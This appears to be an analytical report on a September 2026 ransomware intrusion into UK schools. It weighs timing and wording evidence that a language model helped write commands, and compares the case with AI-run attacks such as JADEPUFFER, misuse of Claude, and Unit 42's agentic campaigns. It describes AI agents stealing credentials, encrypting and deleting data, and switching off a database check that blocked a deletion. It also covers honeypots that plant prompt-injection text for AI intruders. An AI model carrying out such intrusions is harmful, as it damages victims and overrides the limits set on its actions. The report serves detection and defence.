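In the broad sense, a hybrid attack is any intrusion that a person and a model run together. That covers almost everything between an attacker who never uses AI and an agent that nobody directs. An affiliate who asks a chatbot about one puzzling error message might qualify, and so might the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, in which AI did 80–90% of the work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those two attackers have very little in common, so a school can learn almost nothing from the word "hybrid" alone about how quickly an intruder could move or how many other victims the same person could handle.

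Baciu's narrower version, in which a person picks each task and a model retries until it works, is more useful because investigators can check it. They should find short gaps between retries and longer gaps between tasks. An unattended loop wouldn't need to wait for a person between tasks, and someone typing everything by hand should take longer over a big rewrite than a small correction. But the pattern can't distinguish an automated loop from a person working quickly with a chatbot.

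The label may not matter much to defenders, since Sophos considers the defensive implications similar whether an agent runs all or part of an attack. It matters more to people trying to count these attacks or forecast how common they will become, because the cases they count must be comparable. Guru and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, has no entries yet for AI-directed execution. An investigator can record that an intruder used WMI to run a command on another machine, but has no standard way to record that a model chose the command.

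## How strong is the evidence that an AI took part?

The timing and wording of the attacker's commands are reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI model helped. But human attackers could leave all of these signs too, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often they do.

### The commands of 13 September

The most detailed evidence is a run of four commands that the attacker sent on Sunday 13 September, during the weekend of testing from the database server. Baciu gives the time between each command and the next.

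| Command | Change from the previous command | Seconds since the previous command | Seconds since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell command | – | – | 0 |
| PowerShell command | None | 41 | 41 |
| PowerShell command | One call (a single instruction) changed | 49 | 90 |
| wmic command | Complete rewrite | 47 | 137 |

The complete rewrite came slightly faster than the small correction, whereas a person writing by hand would be expected to take longer over the rewrite. Baciu reports the same pattern across nine retries, each of which came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whatever the size of the change. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Before the retries began, the attacker sent simpler commands two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do. Baciu inferred the division of labour mainly from these timings.

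Coker writes of the "next nine retries", which would put them after the commands in the table, but Baciu's wording could include those commands. The total could therefore be nine or twelve, and either is a small sample from a ten-day intrusion.

The difference in pace between tasks and retries is weak evidence by itself, because most people also retry fairly quickly after an error message and take longer to decide what to do once something has worked. The stronger evidence is that large changes took no longer than small ones.

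Even that has another possible explanation, because the gap between two commands includes the time it takes for the first to run, for its result to come back, and for a person or program to read it, as well as the time spent writing the second. A command sent to another computer can also be slow to fail, because the sending computer may wait for a reply that never comes.

The intruders' implant may have added a further delay. An implant is a hidden program that contacts intruders at intervals to collect new commands, a common way to control a machine, and Baciu mentions one in this attack. If it checked in about every 45 seconds, a command that took ten seconds to write and one that took forty would both start at the next check-in, so their timing would be the same. A gap of 101 seconds would be roughly two intervals. This is speculation, but anyone with the estate's logs could test it.

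Rerunning the unchanged command took 41 seconds, even though it required no writing. If most of that time was spent waiting, the attacker must have had the wmic version ready within a few seconds of seeing the next error, which suggests a model or a file of prepared commands. But the attacker may instead have spent the 41 seconds wondering what had gone wrong, and later spent most of the 47 seconds typing. A short wmic command might be 100 characters long, which would take 30 seconds to type at 200 characters a minute. A long script would be much harder to explain this way.

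Ladner wrote that only agents could have analysed the errors and changed the settings so quickly. That claim is too strong for a gap of 47 seconds. Baciu claimed only that one would expect a person to take noticeably longer.

### Slow for an unattended program

The retries were slow for a program running without a person, though they may have been fast for a person. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents attacking decoy services. One agent, the model Kimi-K3 running in a program called OpenClaw, sent its first 16 requests in about 74 seconds. Near the end of those 16, it was writing a short passage of text for most requests, and the gaps between them were still only about four to nine seconds.

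Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, found that agents they had built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. They later saw an intruder on their public decoy server whose pauses often exceeded ten seconds, and concluded that this was probably a person. The school attacker's retries would also look human by this standard.

JADEPUFFER was also faster. Trend Micro reports that it repaired a failed login in 31 seconds, during which it found a malformed password hash, deleted the broken account, made a new hash, restored the account and confirmed that it worked. The school attacker took longer than that to change one call.

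An unattended loop could be this slow for several reasons. Some models reason at length before they answer, and a model running on the attacker's own modest hardware can be slow at everything. The implant or the network could account for the rest of the delay. One of Pasquini and colleagues' agents made its first two attempts to open a session about two and a half minutes apart, although it may have been working elsewhere on the target in between.

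The security company LimaCharlie expects an agentic attack to show "machine-speed execution punctuated by irregular pauses". The retries Baciu describes don't fit this pattern well, since even the fastest took 40 seconds. A person copying error messages into a chatbot and copying its answers back would explain them at least as well as an automated loop would.

### The wording of the commands

Baciu also lists habits common in text written by language models. The most specific is the attacker's mistaken attempt to use Veeam's web interface through a port (a numbered entry point on a server) and a login method that do not match Veeam's documentation. A model working from memory can easily produce plausible but wrong details. A person can too, especially one who has used a different version of the software or another of Veeam's web interfaces. But a person writing code for an unfamiliar interface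 usually has the manual or a working example open, so this mistake is a somewhat better sign of a model than the other habits.

The remaining signs are confirmation files, self-labelled output and numbered revisions of the same script. A confirmation file is presumably one that a command creates to show that it ran. Self-labelled output includes its own headings, such as a line naming the check just completed. Models routinely do these things when asked to write scripts. But human intruders also write results to a file and collect it afterwards, because a program started on another computer through WMI does not automatically send back its output. A technician working on a difficult script is also likely to save several numbered versions.

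JADEPUFFER left much stronger signs that an AI took part. According to Security Magazine, its commands contained plain-language reasoning, a ranking of targets and detailed annotations. Few human intruders would explain their choice of target in a script that the victim might find. No comparable evidence has emerged from the attack on the schools.

### Observation and interpretation

Bitdefender has records of the commands, including their times and wording, and infers that a model wrote some of them. Baciu calls the model's role in the domain trusts of 19 September an interpretation. The reason given is that the job suits a model, because it is repetitive and problems can be fixed by reading the error and trying again.

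That is a weak reason, because a patient person with a checklist could also do the job, and a competent administrator who had just set up a trust would run much the same checks. Bitdefender treats this as the clearest example of the hybrid approach, which is odd because the published case for it is weaker than the one for the retries. In Coker's summary a human reads the errors at this stage, while in Baciu's account the model does, and the commands fit both versions.

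Bitdefender's researchers also said, in a passage Coker quotes, that nothing in the attack needed "skill or spend that these attackers did not already have". So the attack's success isn't evidence that AI took part, as it could be if the attackers had done something far beyond their apparent ability.

### Could people have done it alone?

The strongest rival explanation for the timing is that the attackers used a prepared playbook. Ransomware crews work from manuals, and a manual with a PowerShell command would sensibly include a wmic version in case PowerShell fails. The attackers could then paste the full rewrite as quickly as a small correction. Labelled output and numbered scripts would also be natural in a kit that several people share. The Veeam mistake fits less well, because a crew would probably have corrected it after the first failure, unless the instructions were written for another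 version. A playbook also can't contain an answer to an error that nobody foresaw, so the explanation is much weaker if the retries responded to details specific to this network.

Ordinary automation is a weaker explanation, because somebody would have had to plan each change in advance. A script can try one method, wait, and fall back on another, and the gaps could vary between 40 and 101 seconds if network delays set the waiting time. It could also write confirmation files and label its output. Under Campus Technology's distinction between agents and older automation, a repeat followed by a small correction and then a complete rewrite suggests an agent, but a script with three planned fallbacks would produce the same sequence.

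A second operator could explain why the pace changed. Perhaps a junior member of the crew sent the slow, simple commands and asked a more experienced colleague for help when something failed. One person could also have prepared the next version while the other waited for a result, which would hide some of the writing time. But a second person would not obviously make the Veeam mistake or the labelled output more likely.

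A person pasting in a chatbot's answers would explain nearly all the evidence. The text would read like a model's writing because a model wrote it, and each retry would take about as long as copying an error, waiting for a reply and pasting it back. Under this explanation, an AI still took part, but not in an agentic loop.

The explanations can also be combined. An affiliate might use a playbook that somebody wrote with a chatbot months earlier. The commands would then look like a model's work even though no model took part in the attack. Baciu's textual signs can't distinguish this from live use, which leaves only the timing as possible evidence.

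### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a way of calculating how far evidence should change an estimate. It starts from prior odds, meaning how likely the claim seemed before the evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that someone thinks, before seeing any commands, that a model takes part in one in five intrusions like this one. The prior odds are 1 to 4. If the signs are six times more likely when a model takes part than when one doesn't, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If they are only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 4, or 33%.

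In counts, the same calculation starts with 100 such intrusions, of which 20 involve a model and 80 don't. If the signs appear in 12 of the intrusions with a model and 8 of those without, then 20 intrusions show the signs, and 12 of them (60%) involve a model. If human crews are tidier and quicker than expected, and the signs appear in 24 of the 80 intrusions without a model, then 36 intrusions show the signs, and 12 of them (33%) involve a model.

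The evidence from the schools is the same in both versions. They differ only in how often people leave such signs when working without AI, and there seems to be no published figure for that among ransomware affiliates. Bitdefender could probably estimate one from its records of attacks that predate capable models, by measuring the gaps between retries and checking how often a large change took no longer than a small one.

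The prior is also uncertain. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure is more than four times the one in five used above. With a prior of 84%, a likelihood ratio of only two would give a probability of about 91%. But an attack could be "linked" to AI because a chatbot wrote a phishing email, which has little bearing on whether an AI wrote the commands used inside a school's network.

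We can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate signs only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model took part, seeing one sign doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the confirmation files, the labelled output and the numbered scripts are each twice as likely if a model took part. Multiplying their ratios gives eight, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 8 to 4, or a probability of 67%. But a methodical person who labels output is also more likely to number scripts. If all three signs come from that one habit, together they are little stronger as evidence than a single sign, and the probability is near 33%.

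The nine retries have the same problem, but worse. If each were 1.5 times as likely if a model took part, treating them as independent would raise the estimate from 20% to about 91%. But a single cause, such as an implant that checks in at regular intervals, would make all nine look alike. They should therefore count as one observation about the attacker's timing, made more reliable by repetition.

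### Research on detecting AI intruders

Researchers have become fairly good at telling AI agents apart, but most of this work starts from sessions known to involve an AI. It therefore can't show how often a method would misclassify a person as an AI, which is the error that matters most in the school case.

Pasquini and colleagues gave 15 models various attack tasks against decoy services. Some services required the agent to name its model or write documents, such as a record of planned changes, before it received fake credentials. On two of the services, combining the declared names with writing style identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs, mostly because agents named their model correctly. Using writing style alone, the classifier was 45 to 54% accurate when it had already seen the same models, programs and tasks. Random guessing would have been about 7% accurate.

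In a smaller test, six models were told to give a false name and did so in 92% of runs. Accuracy in identifying them by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. An attacker can easily tell a model to lie about its identity but may find it harder to disguise how the model writes.

A system called Trace is closer to the school evidence because it uses only the commands that an agent types on a decoy server. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, in a test with seven models and one scenario. This supports Baciu's assumption that models' commands have recognisable patterns. But the test had no "human" option, so a classifier of this kind would attribute a person's commands to whichever model they most resembled.

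Studies of web browsing do include people. *FP-Agent* compared seven AI browsing agents with human users as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a specially built website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the humans, and a classifier based on those differences detected all seven. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) took its human data from more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. But its ordinary bots were simulated, so it provides less evidence about how well an agent can be distinguished from a conventional script.

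Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to recognise 14 models from their actions on web pages. Overall F1 scores, which account for both missed and mistaken identifications, ranged from about 73 to 79 out of 100. According to a summary by Lantern, timing features contributed most, especially how long an agent paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. This is encouraging for Baciu's approach, but the researchers had many recorded sessions from known agents to learn from, whereas Bitdefender had one attacker of unknown type. An attacker could also add random delays.

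The best-known attempt to find AI intruders among real attackers is Reworr and Volkov's honeypot, a decoy system that records whoever breaks in. They placed it at ten internet addresses and hid instructions in it that a language model might follow, a technique called prompt injection. An intruder that followed the instructions was probably not a simple bot, and if it also replied within a couple of seconds, it was probably not a person either. Both tests were needed because most ordinary bots also replied in under 1.7 seconds.

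In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked like possible AI agents. A later count, relayed by the security company Dropzone AI, was nine possible agents and three confirmed in 12.4 million attempts. These figures don't measure how common AI is in ransomware attacks, since nearly all the traffic was automated probing of a public server. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because nobody knows who was behind the sessions. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the researchers' introduction to the project, acknowledges that a person could in theory trigger the prompt injection, which is why they added the time limit.

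Hidden instructions have since become less useful. Pasquini and colleagues tested a published one that asked agents running on five models to report their identity. No agent gave its true name in any of the 30 runs, and every agent whose messages they analysed recognised the trick. However, agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, and such a reply could itself reveal an AI.

Ordinary decoys, such as a fake file of passwords, are an alternative. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. The company says the models fell for the decoys more often, but *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, by the blogger hrbrmstr (2026), reports that the people fell for them about 37% of the time. Decoys would therefore be a poor way to tell a model from a person, though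 they remain a good way to catch either. Typing errors might be more useful, since hrbrmstr recalls watching frustrated attackers work by hand, "complete with typos".

There is also some support for treating repetition as a sign of AI, although people who are stuck repeat themselves too. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) describes an experimental intrusion program controlled by a small language model. The record of its commands clearly showed its failures, including dead ends, blocked attempts and the same kinds of command again and again. Ladner similarly calls the repeated attempts in the school attack "loud" and easy to detect.

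### Who has checked Bitdefender's reading?

No outside expert seems to have published an assessment based on the school's logs. Coker quotes only Bitdefender's researchers and is firmer than Baciu in places, stating that the speed of the rewrite indicates an AI agent. Ahmed is more careful, writing that the timing suggests "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting". These articles all draw on the same investigation, so having several of them does not strengthen the evidence.

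Bitdefender has a commercial interest in the story. It sells endpoint agents and a service that monitors customers' networks, and its advice after the attack included putting an endpoint agent on every machine. A ransomware attack with an AI angle also attracts far more attention than one without. However, Baciu volunteered the main weaknesses of the case, including the lack of access to the attacker's machine and the possibility of copying and pasting. A company that only wanted a headline could have left those out. Someone outside Bitdefender should ideally examine the logs too, but its commercial interest is a poor reason to doubt the timestamps.

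### What would settle the question?

The attacker's machine would be the best evidence. It might hold the program that ran the loop, its settings and a record of every exchange with the model. Pasquini and colleagues note that in another case, the research team Unit 42 identified the model and the agent program because the attacker had accidentally left such files exposed.

A model provider's logs could be nearly as good. Investigators would give the provider the text of the wmic command and the time it ran, and ask whether the model had produced it in the preceding 47 seconds. A match would prove that AI took part, and the type of account might show whether a program or a person was sending the requests. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence that AI wasn't involved, since the attacker could have used another provider or run the model privately.

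The logs from the attacked network could help show whether an AI took part. They may record when each command finished as well as when it started, which would separate the time spent waiting for a command to finish from the time spent writing the next one. They could also show whether each new command addressed the specific error before it. If other 3AM victims' logs contain the same commands, word for word and including the Veeam mistake, a shared playbook becomes much more likely.

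Someone could also build a copy of a small school network with the same faults, have several AI models and several experienced security testers try to get a command running on another machine, and record the time between their retries and the changes they make. With enough attempts, this would give a rough likelihood ratio to replace the invented ones above.

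## Is AI changing ransomware elsewhere?

Investigators elsewhere have better evidence of AI agents running break-ins than Bitdefender could get from the schools. In one attack, a language model seems to have carried out every step of the extortion. In others, the model's developer had records of what the attackers asked the model to do. The evidence that AI has made ransomware more common is much weaker.

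### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's account of the attack, describes it as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

The agent got in through Langflow, free software for building AI applications. Some versions have a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on the machine without logging in. The agent used the flaw to search for passwords, cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to paid AI services. It also took a file of credentials from a file store that still had its default username and password. When the store returned data in a different format from the one the agent had requested, the agent's next command handled it correctly.

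The main target was a separate database server, which held the settings for an organisation's online services in a program called Nacos. The agent connected using the database's most powerful account and tried to create an administrator login for Nacos. Clark's timestamps show that it made a mistake and recovered.

| Time (UTC) | Action | Seconds since the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Creates an administrator account with a faulty password record | – |
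| 19:34:36 | Tries to log in and fails | 12 |
| 19:34:48 | Tries the default password and prepares a simpler one | 12 |
| 19:35:07 | Deletes the account and recreates it by a different method | 19 |
| 19:35:18 | Logs in | 11 |

The first attempt used an outside program to scramble the new password. That program was probably unavailable, which would have left the password record blank. The repair, 15 lines of code, scrambled the password directly. The often-quoted 31 seconds is the time from the failed login to the repair, and the successful login came 11 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to find the cause and write the fix.

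The agent then encrypted all 1,342 Nacos settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. It went on to delete whole databases. When one deletion failed because of a link to another database, the agent switched off the check that had blocked it in its next command.

The victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying, because the agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored it or sent it anywhere. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is an example from Bitcoin's developer documentation. It is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from training data or the operator controls the wallet. According to a comment in the agent's code, the data had already been backed up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

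Sysdig's evidence for an AI is much stronger than Bitdefender's. The agent wrote explanations in its code, ran more than 600 payloads in quick succession, and matched each correction to the error before it. It also acted on text that somebody had planted on the target, in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Trend Micro points out that a person could have done everything the agent did, so the case for AI depends on how the agent wrote and reacted rather than on its techniques.

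The human role is less clear. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions and does not know where the database password came from. Someone may well have supplied both the password and the target, and presumably someone wanted the ransom money. A person may therefore have set JADEPUFFER's goal, as apparently happened in the school attack. Unlike in the school attack, nobody seems to have stepped in between tasks.

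Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" on the Langflow machine, which suggests it was a decoy under Sysdig's control. If so, Sysdig could record the commands sent from it but would know less about the state of the database server afterwards. ManageEngine advises treating JADEPUFFER as one operator with two published campaigns, because Sysdig has not disclosed the number of victims. According to Sysdig's follow-up, *JADEPUFFER evolves*, the operator used ransomware in the second campaign to destroy AI models, which can each cost more than $500,000 to train.

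### Attacks carried out with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000, and used Claude to help choose which data to take and how much to ask for. The criminal did not encrypt the victims' files, so under a strict definition this was extortion without ransomware.

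In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did even more of the work. According to Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself*, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against 30 institutions. Claude stole login details and wrote notes so that a second team could take over. The group sought information and did not demand a ransom.

Anthropic had records of the conversations in both cases, so they are better evidence than the school case that attackers use AI inside a victim's network. They are weaker evidence about ransomware crews, because one attacker worked for a spy agency and the other did not encrypt the victims' data.

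Anthropic concluded from a later study of banned accounts that working through every stage of an attack no longer requires the most technically sophisticated people. Most of the accounts, though, had used Claude for simpler jobs.

### Unit 42's campaigns

The closest parallels to the school attack come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. The paper came out on 2 September, eight days before the first recorded activity on the school network.

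On 24 November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described another set of campaigns, in which attackers gave agents standard tools. Unit 42 tracked more than ten of them between July and September, against targets that included education, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). The attackers first exploited a vulnerable web application to plant a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a website, and then handed the intrusion to an agent.

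One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, roughly one every ten or eleven seconds. Another campaign used more than 8,000 commands over 12 days. The agents left section headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts, much as JADEPUFFER did.

Unit 42 also measured a human operator's pace and found a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands, shorter than the gap before any of the retries Baciu reported from the schools. The comparison is rough, because typing a short command to list files takes much less time than rewriting a failed script. But it is another reason to doubt that much can be inferred from gaps of 40 to 101 seconds alone.

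These campaigns are hybrids in the broad sense because a person hands over to an AI agent. Unit 42 filed its account under topics such as credential harvesting, reconnaissance and remote access trojans, but not ransomware. An intruder who has mapped a network and stolen its passwords could go on to encrypt it, but the campaigns are not evidence that ransomware affiliates in general have started using agents.

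| Case | Who set the goal | Who ran the commands | Evidence of AI | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK schools, September 2026 | Apparently a person | Apparently a person and a model | Timing and style of the commands | 37 encrypted machines, 40 stolen files |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Presumably a person | A model | Explanations in the code, rapid and specific repairs, response to planted text | 1,342 encrypted settings, deleted databases |
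| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | A person | A person and Claude | Anthropic's records | Data theft from at least 17 organisations |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | People | Claude, for 80–90% of the work | Anthropic's records | Stolen credentials and data from some of about 30 targets |
| Unit 42's campaigns, 2026 | People | People at first, then agents | Speed, headings and reasoning notes | Break-ins and mapped networks |

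### Was the school attack the first of its kind?

Baciu called the school attack the first case of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated, while Coker quotes Bitdefender's researchers calling it the first they had documented in Europe. Both statements cover only Bitdefender's own cases, so they could be true even if other companies had seen similar attacks. Woollacott opens with "first case of this kind" without saying that it was Bitdefender's first. Coker's own description of the operation as "unique" also makes it sound more like a world first.

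If Baciu's reading of the commands is right, the school attack may be the first public case of an affiliate of an established ransomware service sharing the hands-on work with a model. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had already disclosed an intrusion that people and a model carried out together, and Sysdig's July account of JADEPUFFER described a ransomware attack in which a model apparently ran commands.

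Even the narrow claim is hard to check, because investigators who weren't looking for signs of AI in 2025 could easily have recorded a similar attack as ordinary ransomware. Sysdig's claim is hard to check for a similar reason, and it also depends on how "ransomware" is defined. If the term covers any extortion over stolen data, the Claude case from August 2025 is a strong competing example, although the person in that case seems to have been more involved.

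### Are there more ransomware attacks?

Worldwide ransomware counts rose in 2026. Bitdefender (2026) counted 831 victims that ransomware groups claimed in January, nearly 10% more than in January 2025. THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026) reports the security company NCC Group's estimate that activity increased by 23% in the third quarter, with the largest shares in North America and Europe.

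By contrast, the UK's official figures fell. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 337 incidents needed support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority, in the year to August 2026. The NCSC rated 80 of them as nationally significant. The previous year's figures were 429 and 204, according to a summary of that year's review by POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

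| Measure | Period | Count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims claimed by ransomware groups worldwide, from Bitdefender | January 2026 | 831 | Up nearly 10% in a year |
| Ransomware activity worldwide, from NCC Group | July to September 2026 | – | Up 23% |
| Cyber incidents that needed the NCSC's support | Year to August 2026 | 337 | Down 21% in a year |
| Nationally significant cyber incidents in the UK | Year to August 2026 | 80 | Down 61% in a year |

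The fall in the UK figures is not evidence that ransomware is declining there, because the NCSC counts every kind of serious cyber attack, including spying, and may have become stricter about which incidents it supports or how it grades them. It also received 1,831 reports over the year, most of which did not lead to support. But anyone who cites the worldwide figures as proof that AI is driving up attacks should be able to explain why the most serious UK incidents fell 61% while attackers were adopting AI.

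Bitdefender's figures come from the ransomware groups' own leak sites, where the groups can post false claims. Early in 2026, a new group called 0APT posted so many doubtful claims that Bitdefender called it a hoax. Leak sites also leave out some real attacks. ManageEngine lists no leak site for JADEPUFFER, so a count based on leak sites would have missed the best-documented AI ransomware case of the year.

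The number of victims who pay can also affect these counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attack 1,000 organisations a month and 300 pay before the criminals name them. The leak sites then list the other 700. If only 200 a month pay the next year, the sites list 800, a rise of 14% with no change in the number of attacks.

Even a real increase could have causes other than AI. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, attributes some of the growth in new groups to "white label" services such as DragonForce's RansomBay. These let criminals launch a ransomware brand on somebody else's infrastructure, which makes it easier to get started with or without AI. Attackers also change targets. *The biggest change in ransomware* (Woollacott, 2026) reports data from the security company Cohesity showing that attacks on the US fell and Europe became a main target.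 Two groups accounted for a third of the UK attacks, so a change in either group's activity could noticeably change the national total.

To show that AI caused an increase, researchers would need to know which crews had adopted it and when. They could then compare how those crews' attacks changed after adoption with how other crews' attacks changed over the same period. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be difficult because evidence of AI use in a single attack is often as ambiguous as it was in the attack on the schools.

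There is also little evidence on whether AI makes each attack more harmful. JADEPUFFER did more lasting damage than a competent criminal would have wanted, because it lost the key. Constantin's example of a very costly attack is the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the carmaker about £196 million directly, but Constantin does not mention AI in connection with it.

### The withdrawn 80% figure

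One attempt to measure AI's share of ransomware attacks ended in embarrassment. In April 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and executives from Safe Security completed a working paper based on about 2,800 ransomware attacks. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the paper attributed 80.83% of recorded attacks to criminals who used AI. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, then published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", and other outlets repeated the figure.

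The paper's title made a stronger claim than its text. If a gang uses a chatbot to write the email for one of its 100 attacks, all 100 are the work of, in the paper's words, "threat actors utilizing AI", though only one involved AI. Even the text's weaker claim needed good evidence about each gang, and critics could not find any.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont, who monitored many of those groups, said the claim was untrue. The paper also described Emotet as AI-driven, though Beaumont said that malware had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, wrote that he "burst out laughing at the title", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Techzine reported that other specialists said it was unclear how the researchers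 had decided that an attack involved AI.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title. The paper could not establish the true share, but its withdrawal does not mean that the share was close to zero.

Beaumont also went too far in saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. That statement no longer holds after JADEPUFFER. Beaumont also argued that companies which respond to attacks keep finding that attackers got in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that argument has held up better.

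### Will hybrid attacks spread in 2027?

Bitdefender's economic argument for expecting more hybrid attacks in 2027 is that a model can take over the mechanical work without the attackers needing new skills or more money. It has not published figures for the savings, but suppose an intrusion takes an affiliate 40 hours, including 25 spent writing commands and fixing errors. If a model cuts those 25 hours to 5, the intrusion takes 20 hours and the affiliate has time for twice as many victims.

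The affiliate will attack twice as many victims only if time was the main constraint. Someone who can get into just two suitable networks a month will finish earlier and wait. The affiliate also has to find victims, negotiate with them and persuade them to pay. But the model costs little to try, and Clark notes that an attacker using a stolen account pays almost nothing.

The argument also explains why a criminal might keep a person involved even when a fully autonomous attack is possible. Ransomware is profitable only if victims believe that paying will help, and JADEPUFFER's victim had nothing to gain from paying. A model that loses the decryption key can cost the gang its payment, while one that gets a command wrong before encryption wastes only a minute. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* warns that agents' payloads are still unreliable and likely to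 produce broken extortion demands. The 3AM affiliate avoided this problem by using an encryptor and negotiation portal that already worked.

ZeroFox makes a bolder forecast than Bitdefender, saying agents will "very likely" reshape the affiliate tier of ransomware within six to twelve months of JADEPUFFER's appearance, which points to the first half of 2027. At the time, ZeroFox had not seen anyone selling a ready-made kit for agentic attacks. By the end of October, Google was already giving advice on intrusions that use ARTEX and similar frameworks.

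Bitdefender's forecast is probably right about the direction, since the attackers Unit 42 described were already combining human and AI work in the summer. The forecast will be hard to check because nobody has a 2026 count of hybrid attacks for comparison. Investigators who have read about the school case will also look more carefully for signs of AI use, so the number of reported hybrid attacks could rise in 2027 even if attackers don't change their methods.

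### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, the same day as Baciu's investigation. In it, the agency forecasts that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. UK intelligence assessments normally use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. In the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC describes the UK as facing such attacks within two years and leaves out the probability.

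This is easy to confuse with another NCSC forecast for the same year, as EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains. The other forecast is that attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology, with or without ransomware. In July the government also rated this "highly likely". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a June speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, and gives the rating as only "likely", which normally means 55 to 75%. The NCSC may have become more confident between June and July, or the summary may have been imprecise.

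Neither forecast covers schools, because education is not one of the UK's designated critical infrastructure sectors. Even a similar attack on a power company might not count. The 3AM encryptor contains no AI, and any model involved was probably choosing commands from outside the malware, so a strict reading of "AI-powered malware" could exclude such an attack.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. Horne argued at the launch that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years on a much larger scale, but has not invented new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

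Figures on how intruders get in support this view. According to Constantin, 88% of the NCSC's incidents at large organisations began with one of four familiar methods: exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that exploits were the most common way in during 2025, at 32%. It was their sixth year in a row at the top, so they led the list before today's chatbots existed. Voice phishing came second at 11%. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6%, which would be surprising if AI-written emails were transforming attacks.

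JADEPUFFER fits the same pattern, relying on a flaw from 2025, another from 2021 and default passwords. Clark argues that agents let attackers try every old vulnerability against every exposed machine with almost no effort, so neglected systems become more dangerous even if attackers learn no new techniques. According to a sceptical article from The Hacker News (2026), many supposed AI breakthroughs work only after someone has switched off the target's defences, but an agent that can check thousands of networks may find many where the defences were never switched on.

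Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Officials point to the number of software flaws developers are now finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in a single month. However, Martin reports that experts have not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find the flaws first. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their networks and can change them, but says they will need investment and clear direction to benefit from it.

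## Why are UK schools exposed?

About half of UK state primary schools and nearly three-quarters of secondary schools noticed a cyber breach or attack within a year, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Interviewers telephoned the schools between August and December 2025. Schools mostly reported phishing and very little ransomware. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file.

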